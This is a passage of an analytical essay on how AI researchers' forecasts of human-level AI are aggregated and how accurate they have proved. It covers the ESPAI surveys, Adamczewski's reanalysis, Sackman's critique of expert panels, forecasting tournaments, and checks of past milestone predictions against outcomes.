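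The method of squared differences allows this because it treats a gap of ten percentage points as equally serious everywhere on the scale. Adamczewski prefers the log loss, which adds up

−[*p* log *F*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *F*(*t*))]

over the three points. This penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches certainty about something the respondent still doubts. By his informal estimate, squared differences gave extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

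Yet correcting this hardly changed the combined forecast. Adamczewski also tried other standard families of curves, and flexible curves he designed to pass through all three points exactly, but none made much difference. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones had so little effect. The gamma distribution can misrepresent individual respondents, but it isn't why the combined forecast is 2047.

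### Averaging the curves

The organisers next average everybody's probability for each year. With *n* respondents, the combined curve is

*A*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*,

and the headline is the value of *t* at which *A*(*t*) reaches 50%.

An example with three imaginary respondents shows how this differs from averaging dates. Each respondent has an exponential curve, which is a gamma curve with a shape of 1. If someone's even-chance date is *m* years away, their probability for *t* years is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). The three even-chance dates are 10, 20 and 200 years away. At 25.5 years, the respondents' probabilities are about 83%, 59% and 8%, which average 50%, so the headline date is 25.5 years away. The median of the three even-chance dates is 20 years, and their mean is about 77.

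Suppose the third person now decides the event will never happen. The mean of the dates becomes infinite, but the headline figure rises only from 25.5 years to 29, because that person already gave the event almost no chance of happening in the next few decades. Averaging probabilities limits how much any one respondent can change the result, however extreme their answer.

ESPAI needs this protection because some respondents write "never". In 2023 the organisers replaced such answers with 100 million years, and they report that the exact number made no difference to their analysis. It would greatly change a mean, however. Adamczewski reports that among people asked for years, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For a 90% chance the mean was about 457,000 years, and four answers of "never" among 875 people would be enough to produce that figure.

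The median is a more serious rival. An analyst can take the middle probability for each year instead of the average, and will get the same curve by taking the middle year for each probability. For the three imaginary respondents, the results are:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 6.7 years | 25.5 years | 150 years |
| Median of the probabilities | 6.4 years | 20 years | 46 years |

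The average and the median give nearly the same results for the early years but differ by a century for the later ones. Once two of the three respondents are almost certain that the event will have happened, the average can rise further only if the third person's probability rises, while that person's answer does not affect the median.

In the real survey, averaging made the headline date slightly earlier. Among people asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but the averaged curve reached 50% after 17. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance within 40 years was 50%, but the averaged curve reached 50% after 34. This is probably because respondents who gave early dates are almost certain of HLMI within a few decades, while many who gave late dates still give it some chance by then.

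If forecasts are scored by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, the average probability is mathematically guaranteed to score no worse than the respondents do on average. The median can score worse. If three people say 0%, 0% and 100% and the event happens, the median is 0%, which gets the worst possible score, even though one of the three was exactly right. The average may still be inaccurate, since it could be only slightly better than a poor set of forecasts.

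Analysts can also average the odds using a geometric mean, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. The ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05% between the two pairs, while the geometric method falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if a person who says 0.1% knows something that a person who says 1% doesn't. But a single answer of 0% forces the combined probability to zero, and many ESPAI respondents gave answers of 0% or 100%. Analysts can replace extreme answers with milder ones to avoid this problem, but the result then depends heavily on the limit they choose.

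### From 2047 to 2073

Adamczewski's preferred analysis gives a much later date than the published one. These are the years in which each combined forecast reaches three levels of probability:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

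He recalculated the date for full automation as 2110, six years earlier than the date Grace and colleagues published. The year 2843 comes from averaging the curves of people who expect full automation within decades with those of people who expect it in the very distant future or never, so it may not be close to any respondent's own answer.

Adamczewski notes that his methods give 50% dates very similar to the published ones when he analyses the two questions separately. Nearly all of the headline's move from 2047 to 2073 must therefore come from combining HLMI and full automation of labour with equal weight. The choice of median mainly affects the outer dates, making the combined forecast look more confident.

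He combines the questions because he thinks readers will remember only one date anyway, and publishing two lets them choose the one they like. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the HLMI date. Combining the answers stops people from quoting the earlier date alone. However, the combined date, 2073, falls between two forecasts that differ by more than 60 years, and it would change if he weighted the questions differently. If respondents had different events in mind for the two questions, 2073 isn't a forecast of either event. He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

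The answers about full automation also show the pattern that worried Derian and Morize. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. An average of about 50% around that time doesn't mean that most researchers think the chances are even. Part of the split may come from the two versions of the question, but either way it can't be seen in the average. The answers about HLMI were less polarised.

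### Uncertainty and disagreement

A chart of the HLMI forecast can show three different kinds of spread, and they are easy to confuse.

Sampling error is the smallest of these sources of uncertainty. Grace and colleagues show it as a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points. With 1,714 respondents, the standard error of the average is at most 50 / √1,714, or about 1.2 points, and the 95% margin of error is at most about 2.4 points. Near 2047 the combined curve rises by roughly one point a year, so sampling error probably shifts the headline date by no more than two or three years. This calculation leaves out non-response bias, which could be larger.

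A change between surveys is less certain, because both samples contribute error and the 2022 sample was smaller. Among people asked for years, the HLMI forecast dropped by 12 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years.

Disagreement among respondents is far larger. Adamczewski reports that, among people asked for years, the middle 70% put the even-chance date between seven and 50 years away (2030 to 2073). Among people asked for probabilities, the middle 70% put the chance of HLMI within 40 years between 10% and 95%.

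The combined forecast ranges from a 20% chance by 2031 to an 80% chance by 2110. This spread mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. If one researcher were certain of 2030 and another of 2100, the average curve would stay at 50% for the seventy years in between, and it would look like the forecast of one very unsure person.

| Kind of spread, HLMI in 2023 | Approximate size |
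|---|---|
| Sampling error in the headline date | Two or three years either side of 2047 |
| Disagreement, middle 70% of people asked for years | 2030 to 2073 |
| Combined forecast, from a 20% to an 80% chance | 2031 to 2110 |

Sackman's demand for standard errors makes sense for a panel of 14, whose median may be off by a decade by chance. For ESPAI, the standard error is the least important of the three figures. A reader who mistakes the thin band on the chart for the range of expert opinion will think that researchers nearly agree. To guard against this, Grace and colleagues explain the band in the caption and draw a random selection of individual forecasts behind it.

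Adamczewski would replace the confidence band with a shaded area containing the middle half of respondents' curves. Sackman criticised quartile charts like this one for leaving out half the panel. Adamczewski would shade only the middle half because an area containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole chart. His version is still more informative than a confidence band, provided readers know that a quarter of respondents lie above the shaded area and a quarter below it.

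### How people quote the date

Most of these distinctions are lost when someone cites the survey. Sarma and colleagues, in their review of AI forecasting for RAND, call 2047 the "median estimate" of a 50% chance of HLMI, but it is the year when an average of curves crosses 50%. A reader could reasonably think that half the researchers gave an earlier date and half a later one. The error in the year is probably small, but the phrase doesn't show how widely the answers varied.

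The mistake matters more for later dates. Müller and Bostrom reported medians of their respondents' answers, and their date for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2075. Among ESPAI respondents asked for years, the median answer for a 90% chance was 50 years, or 2073, which is almost the same date despite ESPAI's stricter definition. But ESPAI's averaged curve doesn't reach even 80% until 2110, so comparing that curve with Müller and Bostrom's median might make it seem that researchers had become much more doubtful about the long run.

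*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, an online post that publicised the reanalysis, highlights the later dates. Its title is fair insofar as most articles citing the survey had left out full automation of labour. But Adamczewski used the same answers as Grace and colleagues, so researchers had not become more cautious. His date is later mainly because he included a question whose results were already public.

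Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year. His shortest recommended summary is that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This is better than one date, but it doesn't show how much the experts disagree, and the combined forecast puts a 40% chance on dates outside that range. His longer version adds that a quarter of the experts gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, while another quarter gave it more than 60%.

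## Do AI researchers forecast AI well, and better than other people?

However analysts combine the answers, the resulting date is useful only if the respondents know something about the future of AI. Sackman doubted that experts could forecast complicated events any better than other people. His evidence was only a few small studies, half of which did not compare the forecasts with what later happened. Some AI forecasts can now be checked, because their dates have passed or the milestones they predicted have arrived.

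### Sackman's case against experts

Sackman searched the psychological literature for research on experts and found almost none outside a few fields such as legal testimony. Delphi organisers promised expert opinion, but they rarely said what made someone an expert on the future. Sackman thought nobody could be an expert on the events in a typical Delphi study, because they involved economics, law, public policy, psychology and technology all at once. He compared a panel of specialists to the blind men in the fable who each examine one part of an elephant.

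Sackman thought that Delphi owed much of its popularity to an "expert halo". A halo effect occurs when one attractive feature affects someone's judgement of everything else. A panelist might give an invention an early date because it sounds desirable. With the expert halo, the word "expert" leads the organiser, the panelists and the readers to trust a forecast more than they should. Sackman added that nobody is accountable for the forecast. The organiser only reports what the experts think, the panelists are anonymous, and anyone who acts on a bad forecast can claim to have followed the best advice available.

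Readers of AI surveys can make the same mistake. A date from 2,778 published researchers sounds authoritative, and few people who quote it ask how accurate such researchers' forecasts have been.

To show that expertise made little difference, Sackman collected these comparisons:

| Study | Groups compared | Result | Checked against the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGregor and Cantril, 1938 | Students and teachers, lay people and professionals, over 600 in all | No significant differences in their predictions | No |
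| Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick, 1950 | Better- and less-informed halves of a group of 26 | 56% and 50% accuracy on short-term predictions | Yes |
| Campbell, 1966 | Groups with more and less experience of economic forecasting | More experienced group closer 20 times, less experienced group 10 times, two ties | Yes |
| Dalkey, 1969 | People who rated themselves more knowledgeable and the whole group | No gain in accuracy on almanac questions | Yes |
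| Reisman and colleagues, 1969 | Lay people and experts rating 250 social services in Cleveland | Ratings highly correlated | No |
| Bedford, 1972 | 25 housewives and 26 experts on communications, consumers, sociology and the future | "Remarkably few differences" | No |

Sackman also ran an informal test in a graduate course on computers and society. He asked students to put the events from the 1964 study in the order they expected them to happen, then compared each student's order with the panel's. Over several years, in classes of about a dozen, the median rank correlation was about 0.70, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. He admitted that the test was not rigorous. The students answered about six years after the panel, and he had not shuffled the events or standardised his instructions.

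He concluded that Delphi's emphasis on experts was probably misplaced. If any educated person could produce much the same forecast, the result was informed opinion, and organisers had no right to present it as anything more.

### What the small studies could show

Sackman was too quick to treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that there was no difference. Kaplan and colleagues' better-informed subjects were six percentage points more accurate, but there were only 13 people in each half. Suppose that individual scores within each half had a standard deviation of eight points. The standard error of the difference would then be

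8 × √(1/13 + 1/13) ≈ 3.1 points,

and the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 12 points. A result like this can't distinguish useless knowledge from a considerable advantage. The better-informed people were also not experts in the usual sense, since Kaplan and colleagues had divided the group by a test of general knowledge.

Campbell's result looks more like evidence for expertise than against it. His more experienced forecasters were closer to the truth than the others in 20 of 30 comparisons. Sackman called this advantage marginal because two equally good groups would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. But even if experienced forecasters really did win two comparisons out of three, a test with 30 comparisons would reach the usual 5% significance level less than half the time.

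Sackman's best argument was that people who advertise expert forecasts ought to show that experts forecast better, and by 1974 they had not. This justified calling the advantage unproved, but he went further and said that experts and non-experts "consistently" gave indistinguishable answers on social questions.

Three of the studies in the table measured agreement between groups, not accuracy. Bedford's experts and housewives may have been equally right or equally wrong about communication services in the home. The housewives may also have known things about home life that the experts didn't. In the Cleveland study, participants judged how valuable various social services were, a question no later event could settle.

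The students' correlation of 0.70 has the same limitation. For *n* events, the rank correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between the two positions given to an event. The 1964 automation list had 25 events, so a correlation of 0.70 means that the two orders typically differed by five or six places. It also ignores the dates themselves. A student who expected everything 30 years later than the panel did could still have had a perfect score.

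More importantly, the panel's order was partly wrong. Gordon and Helmer listed the events by median date, with the widespread use of robots as household servants and refuse collectors before a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test. Machines can now score that high, but robot servants are still rare. A student who put these two events in the correct order would have lost marks for disagreeing with the panel.

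### A tournament for specialists and superforecasters

A fair test of expertise needs several groups to answer the same questions, and the correct answers must eventually become known. The Forecasting Research Institute provided much of this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists. They worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

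The two groups disagreed widely about AI. Grace and colleagues summarise the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

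After four months of argument, the AI experts' median forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters', and few participants had changed their minds. The institute's smaller 2023 follow-up with the worried and sceptical groups narrowed the disagreement only slightly.

Knowledge of AI can't explain the whole gap, because specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave nearly the same answer as the AI experts. People who study catastrophes may give high estimates because they understand better how catastrophes happen. They may also have chosen the work because they already thought catastrophes were likely.

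Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the tournament also included questions about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's review of the early results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Four of the 38 were about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

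| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
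| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. On average, the specialists had given the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had. However, the four results are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and anyone who foresaw that would have done better on all four questions.

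Another possible explanation for the specialists' lead is that specialists generally expect a lot from their own field, and AI happened to be the field that exceeded expectations. The forecasts about climate technology suggest this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

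Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering within their own fields had almost identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. This partly supports Sackman, since specialist knowledge gave no overall advantage over people chosen for their forecasting skill.

The public's results do not support Sackman. Educated members of the public, whom the institute also surveyed, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would be about the third percentile of participants if scores followed a normal curve. Some of this difference may come from effort, because participants had months to think and a reason to be careful. It is still far larger than any difference Sackman found between experts and lay people, and it is a difference in accuracy rather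 than agreement.

The tournament doesn't settle how well ordinary AI researchers forecast. Its specialists worked on topics related to existential risk, whereas most ESPAI respondents have thought fairly little about when human-level AI will arrive.

### How the groups compare in LEAP

In LEAP, none of the three groups always expects faster progress than the others. The table shows two of the panel's median forecasts, the first from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* and the second from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

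| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts more accurately than superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Three companies with five or fewer full-time employees are each worth at least $10 billion | End of 2032 | End of 2033 | End of 2031 |

Knowing a job well can apparently make people expect its automation either earlier or later. Superforecasters expect AI to overtake them at forecasting two years sooner than the experts do, and their experience of the task seems to have made them more confident that machines can do it. Many researchers in ESPAI, by contrast, put work like their own among the last to be automated.

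The second question depends much less on what AI can do. For the event to happen, investors must value tiny companies very highly, and the companies must choose to stay tiny. The superforecasters gave the latest date on this question. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview that the institute published, one of them compared AI capability to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expected driverless taxis to spread slowly because companies have to deal with cities and sets of regulations one at a time.

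Skill at AI research is different from skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues note that studies in other fields have found subject experts to be poor forecasters. An AI researcher may know which methods have stopped improving and which results have been exaggerated. A good forecaster looks up how often similar things have happened, spreads probability over several outcomes and revises those probabilities when new evidence arrives. These habits are useful when the future resembles the past, but they can make a forecaster too slow to accept an unusually fast change, which may be what happened to the superforecasters on the mathematics questions.

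### The automation forecasts of 1964

The 1964 automation panel's forecasts have had 62 years to come true. Gordon and Helmer listed the events by median date, and the IQ-test machine had a median of 1990, so every event above it had a median of 1990 or earlier.

| Event | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link from stores to banks to check credit | 1990 or earlier | In use by then |
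| Automated look-up of legal information | 1990 or earlier | In use by then |
| Automatic translator with correct grammar | 1990 or earlier | Reliable only decades later |
| Widespread robot services, including household servants | 1990 or earlier | Still not widespread in 2026 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on an IQ test | 1990 | Mid-2020s |

The panel did well on storing and finding information, which computers of the 1960s could already do on a small scale. Its forecasts for language, reasoning and physical work were decades too early. These are only a few of the 25 events, so they do not give a success rate for the panel.

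### How the 2016 milestones turned out

ESPAI's 2016 respondents made both kinds of error. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked their median forecasts for 32 narrower tasks against what AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. He used only the forecasts from respondents who were asked to answer in years. To match ESPAI's definition of "feasible", he allowed laboratories an extra year, so he treated a forecast as due if its date fell within five and a half years of the survey.

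He judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks, and he estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The respondents' medians scored 0.21. If they had put every date 1.5 times as far away, their score would have worsened to about 0.27. If they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast, it would have worsened to 0.29.

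This is a respectable result for the overall pace of progress, but a less impressive one for telling tasks apart. Imagine someone who also expected nine of the 32 tasks to be achieved, but had no idea which, and so gave each a probability of 28%. That person would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22,

which is almost as good as the researchers. Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to them, because he usually rounded their probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given. Someone who put a task at 10% after three years and 50% after ten, for instance, counted as having said 10% after five and a half. He also found that shuffling the forecasts among the tasks at random gave a much worse score of 0.31. So the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first, but this score gives them little credit for it.

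The errors have a pattern. The table shows some of the tasks with their median dates for a 50% chance.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Achieved by February 2023 | No clear error |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | Achieved by February 2023 | No clear error |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Too early |
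| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2021 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Too early |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2022 | Not achieved by February 2023 | Too early |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical human | 2026 | Achieved by February 2023 | Too late |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2026 | Achieved by February 2023 | Too late |
| Make a realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 2026 | Achieved by February 2023 | Too late |
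| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Almost certainly achieved by 2026 | Too late |

A median date is the year by which an event is thought to have an even chance of happening, so well-judged medians should turn out too early about half the time. The median dates for eight of the 32 tasks had passed by Levermore's cut-off, and AI had achieved four of those tasks. The other four were laundry and three kinds of computer game. AI had also achieved six of the remaining 24 tasks early, and most of those six involved language, speech or code. Researchers had therefore been too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language.

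The Putnam forecast is the largest error in the table. Levermore correctly marked that task as unmet in 2023, but by July 2025 AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems that can solve famous open problems should also have little trouble with an undergraduate contest. By 2023, ESPAI's respondents already expected AI to achieve the Putnam task within ten years, but that forecast was still too late.

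Other people might score some of the tasks differently. Levermore himself thought that anywhere from seven to 15 could count as achieved. Three months after the launch of ChatGPT, he did not count writing a good high-school history essay as achieved, but he did count explaining a machine's moves in a computer game. Later that year, ESPAI's respondents predicted that AI would be able to explain game moves later than it could write a best-selling novel. Since Levermore thought AI could already explain game moves, at least part of this disagreement was about what AI could do at the time.

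### A Millennium problem, two decades early

In 2023 AI Impacts added a much harder mathematical item, asking when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, would be able to solve one without further human input. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one. Grace and colleagues give no exact year for this item, but in their chart its 50% date falls just after the one for HLMI, which was 2047.

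In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents solved it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The milestone came three years after the survey and more than 20 years before the date by which the researchers had given it an even chance of happening.

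A strict judge might reject the proof if the agents had human help beyond the list of problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. Although this dispute matters a great deal for credit, it has very little effect on the size of the forecasting error, because even if this proof didn't count, an AI system would be very unlikely to need another two decades to solve a problem on the list without such help.

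The forecast left some chance of an early solution. That chance was roughly one in ten if the curve for the mathematical item was similar to the one for HLMI, which reached 10% by 2027 in the same survey. A few results this unlikely should occur among 39 tasks, but the Olympiad and Putnam forecasts were wrong in the same direction, so bad luck is not a convincing explanation. The researchers' dates were also inconsistent, because machines can't do every task until they can do this one.

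In 2025, with two more years of evidence, LEAP's panel considered an easier version of the question, in which AI only had to solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median of 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed much more with one another than with these groups. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Some experts therefore did anticipate the result, but the median doesn't show this, and nobody could have known in 2025 which experts to believe.

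Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did no better. Their median date in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035. The question also requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open for some time after the problem is solved.

### Forecasts for the year 2025

Forecasts made only a year ahead have been much more accurate. The research group Epoch AI helped review a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most found the survey through social media or the newsletter of AI Digest, a website about AI, so they were not a sample of the profession. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. The respondents also expected fast progress, and half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030.

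The first five rows of this table are benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems. The figures in brackets include o3, a new OpenAI model whose results came out around the time the survey began.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
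| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

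The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Progress was faster than the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks and slower on one. The largest error was on Cybench, where some forecasters had not extended the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

The forecasters did worse on what AI would do outside the tests. Revenue was nearly twice their forecast, even though this group was unusually confident about AI. Public concern barely rose. They also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50%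 each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

### Could a ruler do as well?

A forecaster who only extends the existing trend adds no information to it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared participants with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. On average, individual participants, including the superforecasters and specialists, beat neither rule. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over the "no change" rule but not over the trend rule.

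Conditions favoured the rules, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly, such as those in energy. The 2025 survey covered a field that was changing quickly, and the "no change" rule did poorly there. The median forecast was closer to the outcome than the starting value was for revenue and for all five benchmarks, even when o3's scores were used as the starting values for the benchmarks. The starting value was closer only for public concern.

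Extending a trend is a harder baseline to beat than assuming no change, but it depends on the trend continuing. Epoch AI found that many of the revenue forecasts assumed growth of two to three times a year. The survey had supplied an out-of-date starting figure, but even from a better figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have produced only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

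AI specialists seem to forecast best when they can extrapolate from a trend. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) scored his own predictions and got a Brier score of 0.22. He wrote that he had been most accurate on subjects he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and less accurate when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a sense of which research areas were "hot". Metaculus reviewed 64 yes-or-no questions about AI on its site and found that its users' forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Brier scores from different sets of questions can't show who forecasts better, since one set may be easier.

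Forecasters had no useful trend to extrapolate for a Millennium problem. Humans had solved one of the seven since the prizes began in 2000, and AI had solved none. Benchmark scores in mathematics were rising quickly, but nobody knew which score, if any, would correspond to solving an open problem. People forecasting human-level AI face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

### From near milestones to distant ones

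The tournament has so far given no evidence that the people who forecast the next three years best are more reliable about the next 50. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so picking out the most accurate people would not have shown whether the worried or the sceptical participants were right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later.

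One reason is that people can agree on how AI will score on benchmarks and disagree about what the scores mean. Someone may expect AI to master every published test by 2030 and still think it will need another 30 years to be able to run a hospital. Short-term questions can separate the two sides only if their theories imply different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's next large set of questions closes in 2030 and includes some on which the sides differ. For example, specialists gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

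Researchers' past errors are also hard to use to correct their forecasts. Their dates were too late for mathematics and too early for folding laundry. Adjusting the HLMI forecast for the first error would move it earlier, and adjusting for the second would move it later. HLMI requires machines to do both kinds of work, so its date depends on whichever takes longer. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents expected AI to install the electrical wiring in a new house before it solved a long-open mathematical problem. AI solved the mathematical problem first, which shows that machines can be far ahead of the forecast on one task without being any closer to doing the rest of the work HLMI requires.
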